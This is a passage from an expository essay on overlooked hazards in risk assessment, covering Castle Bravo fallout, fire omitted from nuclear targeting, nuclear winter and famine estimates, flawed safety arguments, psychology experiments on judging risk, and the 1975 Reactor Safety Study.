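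An hour and a half after the Bravo explosion, ash began to fall on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5, about 80 miles east of the test site. One of its 23 crew later died. Radioactive powder reached Rongelap Atoll after about five hours. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, many people there took it for snow, played in it and ate it. The military evacuated three atolls, but villagers on Utirik were still waiting to leave two days after the test. Kunkle and Ristvet put the number of overexposed islanders at about 665 and call Bravo the only American nuclear test that promptly harmed civilians.

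Some of the harm took much longer to appear. According to the National Security Archive, the National Cancer Institute later estimated that fallout from American tests might explain 55% of all cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae. Rongelap's people went home in 1957 but left again in 1985, after learning that long-lived radioactive material still contaminated the atoll.

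Scientists had known about fallout since the first nuclear test in 1945. In 1946 the Navy moved Rongelap's people off their atoll before testing two bombs at Bikini, each with less than 1/200 of Bravo's predicted yield, but it did not move them before Bravo in 1954. The wind carried Bravo's ash to Rongelap. Even without the famous lithium mistake, a 6-megaton explosion in the same wind would probably have contaminated the island, though less badly. The planners knew about the hazard but trusted a forecast that left too little room for error.

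Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the bomb, acknowledges in *66 years ago* that the outcry helped bring about the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963.

### Counting blast but not fire

A nuclear explosion over a city starts many fires at once, from its flash of heat and from broken stoves, wires and gas pipes. If there is enough to burn, the fires can merge. As the hot air rises, air rushes in from all sides to replace it, which feeds the flames and makes escape very difficult. Specialists now call this a mass fire, though the older term is firestorm.

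Hiroshima burned in this way in 1945, but for decades afterwards American war planners calculated only blast damage and left out fire. For each target, they estimated the air pressure needed to wreck it and how far from the explosion a given weapon would produce that pressure. In *Whole World on Fire*, Lynn Eden (2003) set out to explain why they left out fire.

The omission grew more serious as the weapons got bigger, for a reason that needs only a little physics. The energy of a blast wave spreads through a volume of air, whereas heat radiates outwards across the surface of an expanding sphere. If Y is the yield, and haze is ignored, then roughly:

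- distance of a given blast pressure ∝ Y^(1/3)
- distance of a given dose of heat ∝ Y^(1/2)

A modern 300-kiloton warhead has twenty times the yield of the 15-kiloton Hiroshima bomb. Its blast reaches 2.7 times as far, but its heat reaches 4.5 times as far. A planner who ignored fire would therefore underestimate the damage from the modern warhead by much more than the damage from the Hiroshima bomb.

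Eden wrote in her book that firestorm damage "would extend two to five times farther than blast damage", as quoted in FSI's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War*. It would therefore cover four to twenty-five times the area. In her best-known example, a 300-kiloton weapon explodes over the Pentagon and fire engulfs 45 to 60 square miles, according to Atomic Archive's *Whole World on Fire* (2005). She concluded that the government had underestimated the damage each warhead would do and so had bought far more warheads than its own plans required.

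Eden's explanation is "how organizations frame the problems they try to solve", in the words of a summary of *Whole World on Fire* from CISAC, the Stanford centre where she worked. The Air Force came out of the Second World War committed to precision bombing of particular factories and bases with high explosives. It therefore knew a lot about blast, hired specialists in it and paid for more research, which made blast easier to predict. Research on fire had no similar backing.

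Planners said they left fire out of their estimates because it was too unpredictable to calculate. Blast depends mostly on the weapon's yield, the height of the explosion and the distance from it, while fire also depends on the weather, the building materials and the contents of the buildings.

The difficulty was real, because nobody had a reliable way to compute mass fires until the 1980s, as Eden had shown and the physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005) pointed out in a review of her *Whole World on Fire*. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found that existing models still cannot properly represent fire in a complicated urban area. Nobody knows much about how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, or whether old city fires are a good guide to modern ones.

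Uncertainty about the size of an effect is a poor reason to count it as zero. If a fire could burn anywhere from ten to fifty square miles, ten is a better estimate than zero. Scientists also knew little about blast at first, and they spent years and a great deal of money learning more.

Leaving fire out made sense only for planners who had to guarantee the destruction of a target such as an arms factory, since rain might put a fire out. An estimate of how many people a war would kill should include the likely deaths from fire, even though some fires might not start. Counting only blast therefore understated the likely deaths among people living near the target.

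Later events give some support to each explanation. Researchers developed methods for predicting fire damage, and planners nearly adopted them in the early 1990s but did not, according to a synopsis of *Whole World on Fire* on the bookseller BookCurl's site. If unpredictability had been the only obstacle, better predictions should have made more difference. But the National Academies' findings suggest that the methods of the 1990s had serious gaps.

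Zimmerman accused Eden of seeing a conspiracy where he saw poorly paid people working under pressure and in great secrecy, in an agency with a lot of inertia. His explanation is also organisational, and not very far from hers. His stronger objection is technical. Eden's comparison used explosions at ground level, but planners would normally choose a higher burst, which spreads the blast much further, so her figures probably make fire look too important relative to blast. He did not dispute that fire matters. He wrote that weapons larger than about 100 kilotons are useful mainly for setting things alight, and that Hans Bethe had drawn maps of the effects in *Scientific American* in 1950.

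The planners discounted a hazard that anyone could read about. The lack of good calculations explains why they had no fire estimate in 1950, but Eden's account better explains why they made so little effort to get one.

### Smoke and sunlight

Planners who left fire out of their damage estimates had no reason to consider smoke. A 1975 National Academy of Sciences study of the worldwide effects of nuclear war covered dust and damage to the ozone layer, but not smoke from burning cities. In 1982 Paul Crutzen, a chemist who had helped explain how trace gases destroy ozone, and John Birks suggested that this smoke might block a significant amount of sunlight.

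The American scientists Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan (TTAPS, from their initials) then tried to estimate how much. They had already studied asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and dust storms on Mars, as Physics Today reported in 1985. They published *Nuclear winter* in *Science* in December 1983. Their main case was a war with more than 10,000 explosions and a total yield of 5,000 megatons.

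According to this argument, the explosions set fire to cities, oil stores and forests, and the fires send up more than 200 million tonnes of smoke. Smoke from burning plastic and oil is full of soot, which absorbs sunlight very strongly. Near the ground, rain would wash the soot out within days or weeks. But soot that gets high enough is above the rain, and as sunlight warms it, it heats the surrounding air and rises further. The smoke encircles the Earth within one to two weeks. In many of the simulated wars, average light fell to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25°C. Crops would fail even in countries that had not been bombed.

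A rough calculation shows why the amount of soot matters, and why the effect does not simply grow in proportion. If there are m grams of soot above each square metre of ground, and each gram blocks the light from k square metres, then the fraction of sunlight that gets through is

e^(−km)

A gram of soot blocks sunlight over an area of roughly 7 square metres. Five million tonnes spread evenly around the world would put about a hundredth of a gram above each square metre, enough to stop 7% of the light. At 150 million tonnes, the soot would stop 87%, and at 75 million tonnes it would still stop 64%. Halving the soot from a very large war would therefore reduce the amount of light blocked by only about a quarter.

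Real soot spreads unevenly, scatters some light downwards and gradually falls out. A detailed simulation of a full-scale nuclear war, described in the earth-science magazine Eos, showed a loss of about 75% of sunlight. In the simulation, temperatures fell by nearly 10°C within two or three years and rainfall by more than half.

The 1983 calculation was much cruder. It used annual average sunlight and treated land and ocean separately, which left out the warmth the sea would supply to the continents. In *Climate and Smoke* (1990), the same five scientists described their original results as first-order estimates. By then Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider had used a three-dimensional model and found a milder cooling, which some people called nuclear autumn.

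The argument over nuclear winter was political from the start. In an essay published the same winter, Sagan (1983) wrote that avoiding the danger would require cutting the world's strategic arsenals to a small percentage of their size. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) describes the fierce debate among scientists and policymakers that lasted through the rest of the 1980s.

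### From soot to famine

In 2022 Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues estimated how many people might starve after a nuclear war. They put different amounts of soot into a climate model and used the resulting temperatures, rainfall and sunlight to simulate four major crops and the world's sea fisheries. They then calculated how many calories each country would have in the second year, once people had eaten the stored food.

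| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Killed by the explosions | Without food by the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The smaller wars are between India and Pakistan, and the largest pits the United States and its allies against Russia. In these cases famine threatens nine to eighteen times as many people as the explosions kill. If the estimates are roughly right, most of the victims of a nuclear war would live in countries that took no part in it.

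The numbers depend heavily on what the survivors do. Xia and her colleagues assumed that international trade in food stops completely, that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock, and that each country keeps as many of its people alive as it can. The trade assumption is especially important for the smallest war, because they estimate that ending trade would leave about 5% of people, or roughly 350 million, without enough food even if harvests were normal. The 255 million in the top row is therefore not an estimate of deaths from soot.

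That objection is much weaker for the largest war, in which crop production falls by about 90%. The outcome is uncertain for wars between these extremes. Even the 47-million-tonne case would leave enough food for everyone if food were shared perfectly equally across the world, households wasted none and all livestock feed went to people. The researchers did not allow for farmers switching to hardier crops, which would help, or for shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would make things worse.

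They also took the amount of soot as given, and this is where most of the scientific disagreement lies.

### How high the soot goes

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos simulated the fires from the war in the first row of the table, in which India and Pakistan each explode fifty 15-kiloton weapons. None of their runs produced a nuclear winter. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot between about 9 and 13 kilometres up, they got much the same cooling as earlier researchers. When they simulated the fires instead, the fires produced 3.7 million tonnes, and nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather could remove it. The resulting cooling was small, mostly in the far north, and detectable for no more than five years.

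The amounts of soot differ by only about a quarter. The height the soot reaches matters much more, because rain washes out any soot low enough for it to reach before that soot can do much damage to harvests.

Alan Robock, one of the Rutgers scientists, and colleagues published a critical comment. One of their main objections was that Los Alamos had simulated an area with too little fuel for a proper firestorm to form. Reisner's team repeated the simulation with far more fuel and produced a firestorm, with air moving at up to about 180 metres a second, but still maintained that little soot would reach the stratosphere. Critics have some reason to doubt that the test was long enough, because the fire simulation covered only 40 minutes and sunlight may take days to lift soot that high.

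A group at Lawrence Livermore, the other main American weapons-design laboratory, modelled the same war again in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020). According to a comment on *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, the Livermore and Rutgers models produce full firestorms that lift soot high into the air. Because Livermore also designs weapons, this makes it hard to attribute the Los Alamos result to weapons designers' interests. The commenter also argued that forecasters should first estimate how many cities would have firestorms, rather than average the competing forecasts, because some city fires would not become firestorms, as at Nagasaki.

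The National Academies' committee reported in June 2025 without settling the matter. Congress had asked for a review, and the committee did no modelling of its own. It followed the whole chain from explosions to fires, soot, climate, harvests and society, and found that uncertainty accumulated at every step. The uncertainty was greatest about the fires and their smoke, and about how people would behave. The committee also criticised earlier studies for assuming wars with tens of thousands of large warheads, which no longer exist in such numbers, or that a country would fire everything it had. It suggested that future studies assume 2,000 warheads for a major war. Its remit excluded fallout (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*), so its list of indirect effects was incomplete.

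Estimates made before 1982 included no figure for smoke. Nobody can say how far they fell short, because no nuclear war has been fought since 1945 to compare them with. The right smoke figure for a small nuclear war could be large or close to zero, depending on fires that scientists still cannot simulate well.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Bravo's designers could have calculated the chance of a 15-megaton explosion very carefully and still have got it wrong, because their calculation left out lithium-7. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a simple formula for this problem. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. Then

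P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the only probability a safety report can provide. P(X|not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

Suppose that experts put the risk of some disaster at one in a billion. Their argument looks excellent, so you allow only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw, and even then you think the disaster has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The probability is

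(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that they made a mistake. If the disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the expected number of deaths rises from 6.5 to about 6,500.

A smaller number from the experts does not help. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. With the same doubts about the argument behind that figure, the overall estimate would still be one in a million.

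A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Long arguments are more likely to contain an error because each step can introduce one. One safety analysis for an earlier collider took about thirty steps to reach a risk below two in a billion a year. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be 0.3%.

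They distinguish errors in the underlying theory, in the model that applies it to a particular case, and in the arithmetic. Castle Bravo is their main example of a bad model, since the designers understood nuclear physics well enough but applied it to too few of the reactions. (Ord and colleagues write that the lithium-7 decayed, when in fact neutrons split it, so small errors get into papers about errors too.)

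A mistake can often make a risk look too high as easily as too low, but when the stated risk is one in a billion, the real one can be much higher and only very slightly lower. Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that the formula forbids everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. They reply that refusing to drop the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out.

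The hardest number to defend is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is wrong. Finding a mistake in a proof that a bridge is safe only returns you to whatever you had reason to believe before you read the proof. It does not mean the bridge will probably fall down. If your earlier estimate of the risk was also one in a billion, the formula gives one in a billion, and the thousandfold increase disappears. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what value to use for the collider. They suggest looking for separate arguments that do not share the same weak point. A 2008 study of black holes at the collider did this. It argued that the black holes would evaporate, that any which did not evaporate would keep an electric charge that made them easier to rule out, and that old dense stars would not have survived if such black holes were dangerous.

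The formula is also useful for less extreme probabilities. Reisner's team concluded that a limited nuclear war was highly unlikely to cause significant global cooling. Suppose that means a 1% chance if their fire model is sound, but there is a 30% chance that the model is badly wrong, in which case the chance of serious cooling is 50%. The overall chance is then 0.01 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3, or about 16%. These numbers are only illustrative, but with anything like them, nearly all of the risk comes from doubt about the fires, so a better experiment on how cities burn would change the answer far more than a more detailed climate model.

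## Experiments since the 1970s on the hazards people leave out

The designers of Castle Bravo left lithium-7 out of their calculation, and the ozone forecasters left out clouds. Both groups worked carefully, but from an incomplete list of causes. In the 1970s psychologists began to test whether people notice when such a list is incomplete, and researchers later tested how people judge slow or indirect harms. The results give some reason to expect people to underestimate secondary hazards, though they are better evidence of how individuals think than of how organisations decide.

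### A car that will not start

Engineers can study how a machine might fail by drawing a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the failure and branches into its possible causes. Reactor safety studies rely on them. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one for a more familiar problem, a car that will not start.

The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two more groups saw "pruned" trees with three of the named branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the named causes probably did not cover every possibility.

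Anyone who noticed the gaps should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". Students with the full tree gave 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to other problems. Students who saw a tree without the first three should therefore have given about 46.8% to other problems. They gave 14%. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report these results along with those of professional mechanics who did the same task:

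| Participants | Named branches they saw | Share given to "all other problems" | Share that would have matched the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 students | all six | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students | battery, fuel, engine | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics | all six | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics | battery, fuel, engine | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years' experience, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share into "all other problems", while students with the same pruned tree moved only 16%. But there were only 29 mechanics. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust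 enough.

In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. This is more worrying for anyone assessing a hazard, because leaving out a cause lowered the estimate of the total risk.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, considered three explanations for the low estimates people give for missing causes. People may not think of those causes, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. That trust would be fairly sensible, and the instructions encouraged it by calling the named causes "major deficiencies". But a planner who trusts an incomplete list ends up with the same low estimate as one who forgets what is missing.

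The "correct" 46.8% is an estimate by other students who saw the whole tree, not a measurement of real cars. Seeing "ignition" in print might have made those students overestimate ignition faults. The experiment therefore shows that people's estimates depend heavily on the diagram, but it is weaker evidence of which estimate is closer to the truth.

Other experiments did compare experts' estimates with the truth. In one that Slovic and colleagues describe, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the ranges contained it. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and made independent errors, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 128. Their ranges were too narrow, as was the range of 4 to 8 megatons predicted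 for Bravo's yield.

### Deaths that make no news

People also have to think of causes without a diagram, and some come to mind much more easily than others. Slovic and colleagues report a study in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans died each year from each of 40 causes. As a starting point, the researchers told them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 a year.

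Participants typically guessed that tornadoes killed 564 people, when the real figure was about 99, and that diabetes killed 1,476, when the real figure was nearly 39,000. They thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed about fifteen times as many.

People tended to overestimate deaths from all rare causes and underestimate deaths from all common ones, which explains part of their error. But this tendency cannot explain why they thought homicide killed nearly four times as many people as diabetes, when it killed only half as many. Slovic and colleagues suggest an explanation based on availability, the psychological term for how easily people can remember or imagine an event. In alternate months over one year, two American newspapers reported 486 deaths from homicide and one from diabetes. This correlation does not prove that the coverage caused the error,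 because the papers may have followed their readers' interests as well as shaped them.

The causes of death that people underestimated tended to be undramatic, to kill one person at a time and to be common in nonfatal form. Bilharzia and lead poisoning both fit that description well. A refinery worker who is poisoned by lead, becomes violent and dies is much easier to remember than a child who is exposed to it and does slightly worse at school.

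### Twenty small chances

A new technology can cause harm in many ways, each of them unlikely. Even someone who thinks of them all may misjudge the chance that at least one will happen.

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on one simple event and a gamble on a combination of events. They tended to overestimate the chance that several events would all happen and to underestimate the chance that at least one would. In an article in *Science* in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described some of these bets. One was on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another was on drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag in which only a tenth were red, with the marble going back each time. Most people preferred the first bet. The chance of winning it is 50%, while the chance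 of winning the second is

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%

The two bets are so close that a tiny error would make someone choose wrongly. The choice shows which way people err, but not by how much.

The error could matter more for a long list of hazards. Suppose that a project has twenty independent routes to serious harm, each with a 2% chance. The chance that none of them happens is 0.98 multiplied by itself twenty times, so the chance of at least one is

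1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.668 = 33%

A committee that considered twenty routes to harm one at a time might reasonably call each unlikely and then approve a project with a one-in-three chance of harm. If it had thought of only ten of them, it would calculate the chance as 18%, even with correct arithmetic.

Independence is a strong assumption. The chance of at least one harm is 2% if a single event would set off all twenty, and 40% if no two could happen together. Secondary hazards often share a cause, as when a dam helps both water plants and snails by keeping out salt. An assessor needs to know how the routes to harm are connected, as well as how many there are.

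### Naming the parts

The fault-tree results are an example of a more general effect. According to *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994), people's judgements of an event's probability depend partly on how the event is described. "Death from natural causes" and "death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" cover the same deaths, but the second brings more of them to mind.

The theory assigns each description a level of support, s, meaning roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

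P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A splits into two separate parts, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Naming the parts of a hypothesis can raise its support but cannot lower it. Suppose "the dam will harm people's health" has a support of 2 in a planner's mind, and "it will not" has a support of 8. The planner judges the chance of harm to be 2/10, or 20%. A colleague then asks separately about malaria, bilharzia and other diseases, and the planner gives them supports of 1, 1.5 and 1. These add up to 3.5, so the judged chance rises to 3.5/11.5, or about 30%, although nobody has learned anything new about the dam.

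Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students to estimate the probability of different causes of death for a randomly chosen American. Students who judged natural causes as a single category gave them an average probability of 58%. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%, which was closer to the true figure of more than 90%. Separate judgments also raised the total for unnatural causes, from 32% to 53%, but this took it further from the true figure of under 10%.

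Splitting a category into parts may therefore correct an underestimate or make an overestimate worse, so listing more ways that things could go wrong won't necessarily improve a forecast. Slovic and colleagues give an example from the 1970s, when leading researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, publicly raised some remote and hypothetical dangers. They soon regretted it, because discussing the dangers made them seem more real. Asking for frequencies may help a little. Tversky and Koehler found that splitting had a smaller effect when people estimated how many cases in a group would have each cause than when they estimated the probability for a single case.

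### Running an imaginary country

Unlike fault trees and marbles, a secondary hazard usually develops over time and in response to what people do. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner studied this with computer simulations, which he described in *The Logic of Failure* (published in English in 1996). In one, twelve participants tried to improve life in Tanaland, an imaginary region of East Africa where they had almost unlimited power. In another, 48 participants each spent ten simulated years as mayor of Lohhausen, a small town with a watch factory.

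In Tanaland, a typical participant improved medical care and the food supply, and things went well for some years. But because fewer people died, the population eventually outgrew the food supply, and there was a famine. The participants had mostly dealt with immediate problems without asking how their solutions would affect everything else.

The early results were so reassuring because food per person falls slowly at first. Suppose the population grows by 3% a year, while the harvest grows each year by a fixed amount equal to 3% of the first harvest. After ten years, food per person is still 97% of its starting level, a drop hardly anyone would notice. After thirty years it is only 78%, and someone who waited for hunger before acting has to feed nearly two and a half times as many people as at the start.

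Some participants did well. In Lohhausen, intelligence-test scores did not predict which ones would, but the better mayors asked more questions about causes and checked the results of their decisions more often. This suggests that people can learn to look for side effects, although the more careful participants may have differed from the others in some way the tests did not measure.

Dörner's regions were only equations that his team had written. A participant could fail through carelessness or because they had a different, perhaps reasonable, idea of how a region works, and it is hard to tell which. But real cases resemble the simulations. Slovic and colleagues write that experts are often slow to notice gradual, cumulative effects, such as those of acid rain, and often fail to predict how people will respond to safety measures. For example, dams and levees make floods rarer, so people build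 more on the flood plain, and the average yearly damage ends up larger than before.

### Harm at one remove

Participants in the experiments so far mostly failed to see a harm, but people can also see one clearly and mind it less because it is indirect. Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron tested this in 2002 by asking people to compare two actions that did the same amount of harm. Ziano, Wang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in *Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* (2021).

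In one story, a parasite threatens a zoo that keeps 200 species found nowhere else. The zookeeper can painlessly poison the animals in which the parasite breeds, which will make five species extinct, or he can poison the parasite itself with a poison that will also make five species extinct. In the other story, an official breaks the rules to stop a former alcoholic from getting the next available liver, either by lowering the man's priority score by 20 points or by raising everybody else's by 20.

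Royzman and Baron's 54 online participants tended to think direct harm was worse than indirect harm, with an effect size of 0.70. An effect size compares a difference with how much people vary, and researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Ziano and colleagues found effects of 0.41 and 0.55 among 46 students in Hong Kong, and 0.24 and 0.36 among 314 Americans. The preference for indirect harm is therefore probably real, but weaker than it first appeared.

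It is also far from universal. Judging from the published averages and spreads, about 43% of the Americans thought the direct killing in the zoo was worse, 17% thought the indirect killing was worse, and 40% saw no difference. In the liver story, more than half saw no difference.

The zookeeper knew that five species would die whatever he did, so the experiment measures how much people blame him rather than whether he could foresee the harm. It is therefore relevant to hazards that somebody knew about and discounted. An official who expects less blame for a disease spread by snails than for a collapsing wall has less reason to prevent the disease, even if both would kill the same number of people. This is only a plausible extension of the results, since nobody in these experiments had to make such a decision.

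People may also blame someone less for causing harm through another person. Paharia, Kassam and colleagues examined this in four experiments in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (2009). Ziano and colleagues note that people's judgements in that study depended on whether they considered direct and indirect harm separately or side by side. In real decisions, people rarely have an equally harmful direct alternative to compare.

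### Seeing it coming afterwards

People may foresee hazards reasonably well, and their failures may look so bad only in hindsight. Once we know that a dam spread bilharzia, the standing water and the snails seem like obvious warnings. Baruch Fischhoff, one of the fault-tree researchers, had already studied this problem. In *Hindsight bias*, he recalls drawing on Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor, which showed how people blamed the naval commander for missing signals that had been hard to distinguish from noise before the attack.

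In his 1975 experiments, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), Fischhoff gave students at two Israeli universities short accounts of events unfamiliar to them, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the account and judged how likely each of four outcomes had been. Others read the same account with one of the outcomes added as if it were true. Fischhoff assigned these outcomes at random, so most of them were false.

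Students who did not know the outcome gave the British a 34% chance of victory and the Gurkhas a 21% chance. Those who read that the British had won gave a British victory a 57% chance, and those who read that the Gurkhas had won gave a Gurkha victory a 38% chance. Across all the events, the reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24 comparisons of this kind, by an average of 11 percentage points.

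Learning how something turned out can be a good reason to change your mind about how likely it was, but these students changed their minds in much the same way about things that had never happened. They also considered the British officers' early defeats more important if they thought the British had gone on to win. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

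Attempts to repeat these experiments have given mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a medium effect of 0.60. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a public catalogue of replications, also lists failed replications from 2024 and 2025, the later of which concluded that Fischhoff's experiment had low replicability. Hundreds of other papers have studied hindsight bias using different events and methods, so these two failures are not enough to show that it does not exist, but they are a reason to doubt that every version of the experiment will produce it.

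Hindsight bias may also depend on how the outcome is explained. In a later experiment, it occurred when researchers attributed the outcome of the war to a cause that fitted the rest of the story, such as the discipline of the troops, but not when they attributed it to a freak downpour in the dry season. We should therefore be especially suspicious of our own hindsight when a disaster has a neat explanation, as the ozone hole does now.

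In Fischhoff's experiments, learning that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds people assigned to it. If planners had put the risk of an outbreak at 10% (odds of one to nine), an effect of that size would make the risk seem in hindsight to have been about 18% (two to nine). That would be unfair to the planners, but it would not make a remote possibility seem obvious. Nobody knows whether the effect is larger after a real disaster, when people are angry and looking for someone to blame.

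Hindsight bias cannot explain the fault-tree results, because nobody in that experiment knew an outcome. It also cannot explain the warnings about leaded petrol, which a stenographer recorded in 1925. It is a much stronger objection to claims that someone "should have known" when the only evidence is how clear the danger looks today.

### What a laboratory leaves out

Most of these participants worked alone, on unfamiliar problems, with little or nothing at stake. An organisation can do better. If a hydrologist, a doctor and a fisheries biologist each draw a fault tree for the same dam, the combined tree should have fewer gaps than any of the three.

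Organisations can also do worse than the participants in these experiments, for reasons the experiments did not test. The lead industry controlled the research on a hazard. American war planners had spent decades hiring experts on a hazard other than the one they overlooked. In other cases, people knew about a hazard but worked for a ministry that was not responsible for acting on it.

The students given a pruned fault tree had to write down a number for "all other problems" because the page had a line for it, but engineers building a real dam may not have to. In 1980 Slovic and colleagues observed that typically nobody calculated the chance that a new dam would fail, although about one in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir was first filled.

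## Reactor accidents and the limits of prediction, 1975 to 1993

Unlike most dam builders, American nuclear engineers in the 1970s tried to calculate the chance of an accident that had never happened, in which the fuel in a commercial reactor would melt and release its radioactivity. Less than four years after they published their estimate, part of the fuel in a Pennsylvania reactor melted.

According to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021), the US Atomic Energy Commission had recruited Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by March 1972 to lead a study of reactor safety. The study took sixty people three years and cost about four million dollars. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the project in 1975, published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), better known by its report number, WASH-1400. NRC's *The Reactor Safety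 Study* (2011) acknowledges that some officials had wanted the study to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other disasters.

### Multiplying along the branches

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because the radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. If the cooling water drains away and nothing replaces it, the fuel melts. Rasmussen's team used event trees to trace how this might happen. Event trees work forwards from a first failure, unlike the fault trees in the psychologists' experiment, which work backwards.

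In a simplified example, a large pipe breaks. The analyst then asks whether the plant has electric power, whether the emergency cooling works, whether the systems that remove radioactivity work, and whether the containment building holds. Four yes-or-no questions give sixteen paths, but without power none of the other systems can run, so nearly half the paths disappear. If the failures are independent, the probability of any path is the product of the probabilities along it. Suppose that such a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years, the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, and the containment then fails one time in ten. The chance of all three in a given year is

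1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000

Few records existed of whole cooling systems failing, so the team used fault trees to break each system into pumps, valves and switches, for which there were failure records, many of them from other industries. If a system needs two kinds of electric current and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the system's chance of losing power is roughly the sum, two in a thousand. If either of two power supplies would be enough, the system loses power only when both fail, so the chances are multiplied.

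Multiplying failure probabilities produces very small numbers, but it is correct only if the failures are independent. If two pumps each fail one time in 100, multiplying predicts that they will fail together one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that stops both, such as a flood or a careless mechanic who services both, they will fail together about one time in 1,000. Rasmussen's team knew this and put a lot of effort into looking for shared causes.

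The 1975 Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty factor of five either way. For 100 reactors, that is a chance of one in 200 each year. The study predicted that most core melts would kill nobody outside the plant. It estimated that an accident killing 1,000 or more people would happen about once in a million years across all 100 reactors, as often as a meteorite would kill that many.

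The comparison with meteorites counted only people who died soon after the accident. Elsewhere in the summary, a table showed that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year would cause about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. That would be around 5,000 cancers over thirty years, while the largest number of early deaths in the study was 3,300. The team left delayed cancers out of their most memorable charts because, they said, other kinds of accident had no comparable figures.

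### What the Lewis review found

Critics attacked the study, and in 1977 the NRC asked seven outsiders, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and an important advance. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that the range of error was "greatly understated".

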